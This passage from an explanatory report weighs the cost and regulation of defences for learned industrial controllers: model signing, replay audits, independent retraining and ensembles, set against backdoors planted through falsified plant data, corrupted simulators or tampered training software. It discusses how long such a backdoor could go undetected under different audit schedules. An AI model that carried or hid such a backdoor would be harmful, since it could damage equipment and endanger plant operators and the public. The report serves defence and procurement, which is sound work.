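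Owners may also stop paying for upkeep. According to AIChE's *Advanced Process Control Capital Investment* (2020), APC projects often pay for themselves within two years, but more than 65% deliver no benefit after 18 to 24 months, largely because nobody maintains them. A neglected second simulator would match the real column less closely over time, and the two controllers would disagree increasingly often for harmless reasons. A plant that isn't prepared to pay the $25,000 a year should probably not build a second simulator.

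### The cost of waiting

Each check can also delay a better controller. Assuming a new version saves 2% of the column's 10 tonnes of steam an hour and steam costs $30 a tonne, each week of delay costs about $1,000. The delay from an overnight replay costs almost nothing, and the delay from four days of bitwise reproducible training costs under $600. If the second party takes three weeks, the plant loses about $3,000, a quarter of what it pays the second party for the work.

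Delaying the first controller costs more, because the plant loses the entire saving during the delay, about $3,100 a week at $162,000 a year. But the plant can avoid most of this loss by having the second party work during the trial period. A six-month trial, like the one at Yokkaichi, would leave ample time to train and compare a second controller.

When an update corrects a dangerous fault, the plant can switch to conventional control while the checks run, but it loses the controller's savings for that time. Engineers can shorten the wait by installing the corrected version after a signature check and a replay, and comparing it with the second party's controller later.

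### A grid controller retrained every month

Computing costs matter more when a controller is harder to train and needs frequent updates. An electricity grid changes as companies add solar parks or take lines out of service, so a utility might retrain its grid controller every month.

RL2Grid's 48-hour limit would probably be too short for this controller. On a small test grid with 14 connection points, the best method kept the power on for an average of 99% of a simulated month. On the larger grids, with 36 or 118 connection points, no method averaged more than 29%. This estimate therefore assumes that a useful controller needs ten times the computing, or 48 hours on ten servers, which costs $253 a run. All the working hours used for the next table are also assumed, and the hourly rates are the same as before.

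| Measure | One-off cost | People, each month | Computing, each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | $15,000 | $800 | Under $1 |
| Replay audit | $30,000 | $1,600 | $250 |
| Independent retraining | $300,000 | $12,000 | $250 |
| Ensemble of nine | $60,000 | $3,000 | $2,300 |
| Total | $405,000 | $17,400 | $2,800 |

Upkeep and licences add another $60,000 a year, bringing the running cost to about $302,000. Computing accounts for 11% of this, compared with less than 0.1% for the column. The monthly checks also take 1,272 working hours a year. FERC allows 970 hours a year for the paperwork under eleven of its security standards combined, including those on supply chains and network monitoring.

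The total depends most on how long the second party spends on each comparison. If each comparison took 120 hours instead of 60, the utility would pay $144,000 more a year, whereas doubling the price of computing would add $33,500.

Bitwise reproducible training could make computing cost more than all the people, at about $408,000 a year with the larger Open-1B slowdown. Each 48-hour run would take between 10 and 24 days, and at the upper end the controller would be almost due for replacement by the time it was ready. The utility could not simply rent more servers to catch up, because additional copies of a simulator bring diminishing returns, as Tracey and colleagues note. It would do better to give its auditor the same type of server and use deterministic training, which keeps the replay at about 48 hours.

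A three-week comparison does not fit into a monthly schedule either. The utility could sign and replay every version but order an independent retraining only once a quarter, which would save about $98,000 a year. A controller with a backdoor from falsified data or a corrupted simulator could then run equipment for three months before anyone compared it with an independently trained one. To reduce that risk, the utility could order an extra comparison whenever the signed records show a new simulator, training library or reward code, since an attacker has fewer ways in when only the data changes.

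## Whether utilities and plant operators could adopt the measures

Adoption depends on contracts, law and staff as well as money. A plant that can afford all four measures may still be unable to carry them out, because the vendor often holds most of the training pipeline. The plant can check the vendor's signature on a finished controller, but it cannot replay the training run, or have another party rerun it, unless the vendor hands over the simulator, reward code and training software.

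### Who holds the training files

*Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) describes how Yokogawa and its customers divide the work. The customer supplies two years of process history, more than a million rows at one row a minute. The customer later receives a trained model that runs on a separate computer beside the DCS, and Yokogawa holds nearly everything in between.

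Other arrangements give the plant more information about the training. In 2023 Yokogawa launched a reinforcement-learning service for its smaller industrial controllers, which consists of packaged software with optional consulting and an optional training course. If a plant's engineers use such software themselves, they know which logs and settings went into each run, though they still cannot read the vendor's code. A few companies might write their own training software and hold every file.

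| Who trains the controller | Signing | Replay audit | Independent retraining | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor, on its own systems | The plant signs its logs and checks the vendor's signature | Needs the vendor's files or a visit to the vendor | Possible with a newly built simulator | Needs several controllers from the vendor or from other parties |
| The plant, with the vendor's software | The plant signs everything it holds | Possible if the software is deterministic | Possible with a newly built simulator | Possible, but all members share the vendor's software |
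| The plant, with its own software | The plant signs everything | Possible if the software is deterministic | Possible | Possible, with separate pipelines at extra cost |

Even an operator that depends on its vendor can hash its plant's logs before uploading them. If the vendor's provenance record later lists the same hash, the record identifies the right data, although only a replay can confirm that the vendor used them.

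A vendor that refuses to hand over its trade secrets could let an auditor replay the training run on an isolated computer in the vendor's office and take away only the hashes. The vendor could also deposit the files with an escrow agent, a neutral third party who releases them only under agreed conditions, such as the vendor's bankruptcy or a serious incident.

The plant should negotiate these terms before it buys. Once a controller depends on one vendor's DCS, changing vendors is expensive and the plant has little bargaining power. The contract should also require the vendor to keep the seed, the settings and the exact simulator version for each controller.

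### Reinforcement learning as a standard function

*「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (Yokogawa, 17 November 2026) announced that AI functions would be standard in the company's CENTUM control system. Sales of the new version, R7.02, began on 19 November.

*L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), from the French site Le Fil IA, gives more technical detail. It is weaker evidence because AI agents write the site's articles and publish them without human review. It reports that the controller, trained with FKDPP, now runs as a block inside the field control station, the computer that executes the plant's ordinary control loops. Operators follow it on their usual screens, as they would a PID loop. The customer evaluates the trained model before putting it into service. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, according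 to the article, but only plants that move to the new version can use the function.

The change could bring learned controllers to plants that would never have paid for a special project. At Yokkaichi, a joint team worked on the controller for about a year and a half before letting it move a valve. A plant that adds one from a menu may give it much less scrutiny.

It also increases the number of plants that rely on the same training tools. Suppose 200 plants train different controllers with one vendor's software. An attack like TrojanentRL, hidden in that software, could reach all 200, although no two plants have the same logs or weights. But all 200 would also benefit if a second party tested each release on a reference column. If this testing cost $375,000, the same as five years of independent retraining in the column budget, each plant would pay $1,875. The testing would not detect data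 falsified at an individual plant.

A vendor can also build the signature check into the field control station, so that the station rejects any model without a valid signature. Every plant then gets the check without installing a signing tool or training anyone to use it. Because the model and the ordinary control loops now share a computer, the output limits should be stored in blocks that a new model package cannot overwrite.

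### Official guidance

The most detailed official advice on AI in plants is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA, the US agency responsible for the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, published it on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States and six other countries. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor and run physical processes.

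The agencies want plant owners' contracts to require explicit details of a product's AI features. Vendors should also supply a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a product's components, and explain where the AI models come from and who hosts them. They should tell customers if they find signs that the AI could act inappropriately, and let customers switch AI features off.

Plant owners should keep control of their training data and know who can view or change them, including a vendor's staff abroad. They should test an AI system on dedicated test equipment before it enters production, moving to more realistic tests with real hardware as the system matures. They should also keep the ability to return to conventional automation or manual operation, with set thresholds for when the plant switches over.

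This advice supports parts of signing and versioning, but the agencies do not ask for digital signatures on models, reproducible training, retraining by a second party or ensembles. For data security, they refer readers to guidance on signed datasets, which NSA and its partners issued in May 2025 but did not write specifically for OT.

According to CISA and its partners, the minimum contents of an SBOM are the same for AI software as for any other software, although a G7 working group has discussed additions. An SBOM for version 14 of the column controller could therefore list every library but omit the simulator, the 500 days of logs and the reward code.

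Most of the agencies' examples concern models that predict faults or advise staff, and the longest describes a fictional system that forecasts generator failures. For AI that acts on equipment directly, the agencies recommend limiting control without a human in the loop and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. The column controller makes 1,440 decisions a day, too many for anyone to usefully approve each one. A plant following this part of the advice would therefore tend to adopt limits and alarms instead of checks on training.

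The agencies also recommend updating models regularly with new plant data. This keeps a controller accurate, but every update gives an attacker another chance to corrupt the training. They advise validating models in simulation before deployment, which would catch many ordinary faults but not an attack like Daze.

Everything in the document is voluntary. BP and some Australian infrastructure organisations contributed to it, alongside security and networking companies such as Cisco and Nozomi Networks. No maker of distributed control systems is listed as a contributor, although much of the advice depends on those makers cooperating.

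### What the binding rules require

NERC's standards come closest to requiring one of the four measures. CIP-010, the standard for changes to the computers that run the high-voltage grid, requires companies to verify software, a duty FERC included in its cost estimates. Version 4 applies this requirement to new software on a company's more important systems. The company does not have to verify the software if the supplier neither digitally signs it nor offers another way to check it.

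The duty to verify in CIP-010 covers operating systems, firmware, commercial and open-source applications, and security patches. It does not cover custom software, which the standard lists separately. A learned controller trained for a single utility could count as custom software, in which case this rule would not require the utility to check the controller's signature.

CIP-013, the purchasing standard, is broader. A utility's supply-chain plan must address how it will verify all software and patches from vendors, with no exception for custom software. But the utility can comply even if the vendor rejects its terms, because the standard does not govern the contract's final terms or whether the vendor meets them. FERC ordered NERC in 2025 to revise the supply-chain standards, and NERC could close both gaps in that revision by explicitly naming trained models and their data.

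IEC 62443-4-1 is an international standard for how vendors develop industrial control products. It binds a vendor when a customer writes it into a contract. The vendor must then provide a way to verify the integrity of all scripts, programs and other important files in the product. It must also protect its signing keys and manage the risks of components from other suppliers. Trained weights are clearly important files, but a vendor could argue that a model trained after delivery is part of the customer's configuration rather than the product. The contract can settle this with one sentence stating whether such a model counts as part of the product.

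Yokogawa announced a cybersecurity certification for CENTUM VP in April 2026, seven months before it announced R7.02. A buyer should also ask whether the certificate covers the new AI functions and the tools that train the models. In 2022 the security company Forescout studied 56 vulnerabilities in industrial products from ten vendors (OT:ICEFALL) and found that 74% of the affected product families had some kind of security certification.

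The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to companies that sell hardware or software in the EU. They have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and their remaining duties begin on 11 December 2027. From that date, products must protect their programs, commands and settings against unauthorised changes, and manufacturers must distribute updates securely. Signing is the usual way to do both. Manufacturers must also draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM) covering at least the top-level components, but they do not have to give it to customers. The Act may not cover a vendor's cloud training service, because it covers remote services only if the product cannot perform one of its functions without them, and a trained controller can run without that service.

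The EU's AI Act makes more demands on training but covers fewer controllers. Its high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity but, as Le Fil IA notes, not in chemicals or refining. The same article reports that an amendment adopted on 8 July 2026 excludes systems that only optimise or automate a process, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Whether a controller that moves valves counts as high-risk would then depend on each site's risk analysis. The duties for high-risk infrastructure systems are due to apply from 2 December 2027.

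Under the Act, a provider of a high-risk system must document where the training data came from and how the provider prepared the data. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures against poisoned data and against tampered components used in training. The Act mentions technical redundancy, such as backup plans, as one way to make a system robust. It does not require anyone to repeat the training, and providers of infrastructure systems assess their own compliance without an outside body.

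Under this legal test, a controller may fall outside the high-risk category if its plant has good interlocks, because the operator can then show that a failure would endanger nobody. The controller could still cause waste and wear, which interlocks do not stop.

| Rule or guidance | Signing | Replay audit | Independent retraining | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP-010 | Requires verification if the supplier offers a method; may exclude custom controllers | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
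| NERC CIP-013 | Requires a plan for verification | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| IEC 62443-4-1, by contract | Requires a way to verify files | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027 | Supports through duties on integrity and updates | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| AI Act, high-risk systems only | Supports through data records and protection against poisoning | Supports indirectly, since an auditor could use the records | Not covered | Supports redundancy in general |
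| CISA and partners, voluntary | Supports through SBOMs and data control | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| NSA and partners, voluntary | Recommends for training data | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

### What companies can manage today

Small utilities have the least capacity to adopt the measures. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and more than nine in ten serve 10,000 people or fewer. In a 2021 survey by the Water Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, about 31% of the utilities that answered had identified all the devices on their OT networks. A utility without such a list has no reliable place to record which controller version runs where. The survey is five years old, and the utilities that chose to answer may not be typical.

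Inspections found similar weaknesses. The US Environmental Protection Agency reported in May 2024 that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September had violated basic legal requirements for risk assessment and emergency planning. Some had never changed default passwords. In November 2024 the agency's inspector general reported that a scan of 1,062 drinking water systems had found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 of them, which together served about 27 million people.

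Attackers have used such weaknesses. In November 2023, a group took over a device that regulated water pressure for the municipal water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and staff switched to manual operation. US agencies linked the group to Iran's Revolutionary Guard and warned other utilities about devices of the same make that were exposed to the internet and still had the default password.

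Larger companies have more staff, but they also find verification difficult when their equipment does not support it. About a fifth of the vulnerabilities in Forescout's 2022 study allowed an attacker to manipulate firmware, a device's built-in software. Plants cannot check firmware signatures if the vendor does not provide them. It is harder to establish how often plants check the signatures that vendors do provide. CIP-010 gives grid companies a legal reason to check, but small American water utilities have no comparable duty.

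CISA and its partners warn that OT staff may misread the output of AI systems or lack the expertise to fix them. Staff who rely on AI may also lose the skill to run equipment by hand. That loss would especially weaken an ensemble, because its disagreement alarm is useful only if someone can take over the valves. A plant that installs an ensemble should have operators practise manual control regularly, including at night and during start-ups.

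Donepudi and colleagues report that the Yokkaichi controller resumed work after a routine shutdown without retraining, and that FKDPP does not need retraining for every operational change. They work for Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, so they have an interest in that conclusion. If the same is true at other plants, a plant would need audits only once or twice a year and could hire an outside auditor each time instead of employing a specialist.

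### Three views on adoption

One view is that regulators and buyers should require the measures from vendors now. Vendors have the files and the specialists, and they can spread the cost over all their customers. Record-keeping is also easier to add to a new product than to thousands of controllers already in use, since nobody can recover a seed or simulator version that the vendor did not save. Vendors who sell in the EU have to improve their update systems by December 2027 anyway.

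The difficulty is requiring all four measures at once. A vendor that trains with another company's compiled simulator may be unable to make its training bitwise reproducible. No official standard defines how different a second controller may be, or how independent its maker must be. A vague legal duty would encourage vendors to hire a friendly second party that uses the same simulator. Signing and retention of training records are mature enough to require now, but retraining and ensembles are not.

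Another view is that the costly measures should be reserved for controllers that could do serious harm within their limits. For the column, signing and replay together cost about a tenth as much as independent retraining. An engineer who spends sixty hours comparing two low-risk controllers also has less time for one that could damage a compressor.

This approach requires someone to rank the controllers by risk, and a plant that ranks its own saves money by ranking them low. The ranking can also go out of date. A controller that adjusts one column may become more dangerous when the plant connects it to a second unit, or when the vendor installs the same model at 50 other sites. A plant should therefore review the ranking whenever it gives a controller more equipment to control, and tell the vendor's other customers if it finds a fault.

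A third group would spend first on basic security and run-time limits. Attackers have repeatedly entered plants through ordinary weaknesses, but no plant is known to have had a backdoored learned controller. An attacker who can log in with a default password does not need to corrupt a simulator. Changing that password takes minutes, and run-time limits also guard against ordinary faults.

For a small utility, this is the right order of spending. But a plant's passwords do not protect the vendor's training server, and its limits do not prevent waste. Signing also takes little from the utility's budget, because the vendor does most of the work. A utility can fix its remote access this year and still require in its next purchase contract that every model carry a valid signature.

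The three views conflict less when each measure has its own payer and timetable. Vendors can sign models and keep training records for everyone. Plants can decide, controller by controller, whether to pay for a replay or a second training run. Plants that have not secured their networks should do that first.

### A refinery, a grid operator and a small water utility

| Measure | Large refinery | Regional grid operator | Small water utility |
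|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | Now, by contract | Now, including custom controllers | Now, if the control system checks automatically |
| Replay audit | Every new version | Every new version | Through the vendor or a shared auditor |
| Independent retraining | Connected controllers and designs used at several sites | Quarterly, and after major changes to the pipeline | Only as part of a group |
| Ensemble | Only with separate pipelines and trained staff | Trial first, without direct control | No |

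A large refinery has control engineers, operators on every shift and enough purchasing power to negotiate with a vendor. It needs that power because neither NERC's standards nor the AI Act's infrastructure category covers refining. Signing should be a condition of purchase. A replay of each version, on an identical workstation or in the vendor's office, is also reasonable because it costs little.

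Independent retraining is worth the money where several learned controllers act on connected equipment, and the savings there can also be large. Le Fil IA reports that early measurements at the Fadhili gas plant showed it using 10 to 15% less steam and amine (a chemical that absorbs acid gases) and about 5% less electricity. A refinery with savings on that scale could pay for a second simulator of the connected units. An ensemble makes sense only if its members come from separate pipelines.

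At a regional grid operator, a wrong action can cut off many customers within seconds, before staff can intervene. The operator should apply the CIP-010 checks to learned controllers whether or not they count as custom software. It should also replay every monthly version, but its schedule allows independent retraining only once a quarter, with extra comparisons after major changes.

An ensemble suits a grid better than a distillation column in one way, because many grid actions, such as opening or closing a switch, come from a fixed list on which controllers can vote. But grid operators already have conventional programs that calculate whether a proposed action would overload a line. Such a program is the better first check because it does not share the controllers' training. The operator could run an ensemble alongside the program for a year, without letting the ensemble act, and count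 how often its controllers disagree.

A small water utility should first ask whether it needs a learned controller. CISA and its partners advise owners to consider whether an established technology would do the job before they choose AI. A PID loop that keeps a water tank at the right level is cheap, and staff can understand it. If the utility does buy a learned controller, it can't realistically run the signature or replay checks itself, so it should choose a system that automatically rejects unsigned models and ask the vendor for an outside auditor's replay report.

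Such a utility could afford independent retraining only if many similar utilities shared the cost, for example through an association that tests one standard pump controller for all its members. An ensemble would produce more alarms than a small staff could investigate. The utility would do better to spend the money on removing default passwords, closing unused remote access and setting fixed limits on pumps and chlorine dosing that no controller can override.
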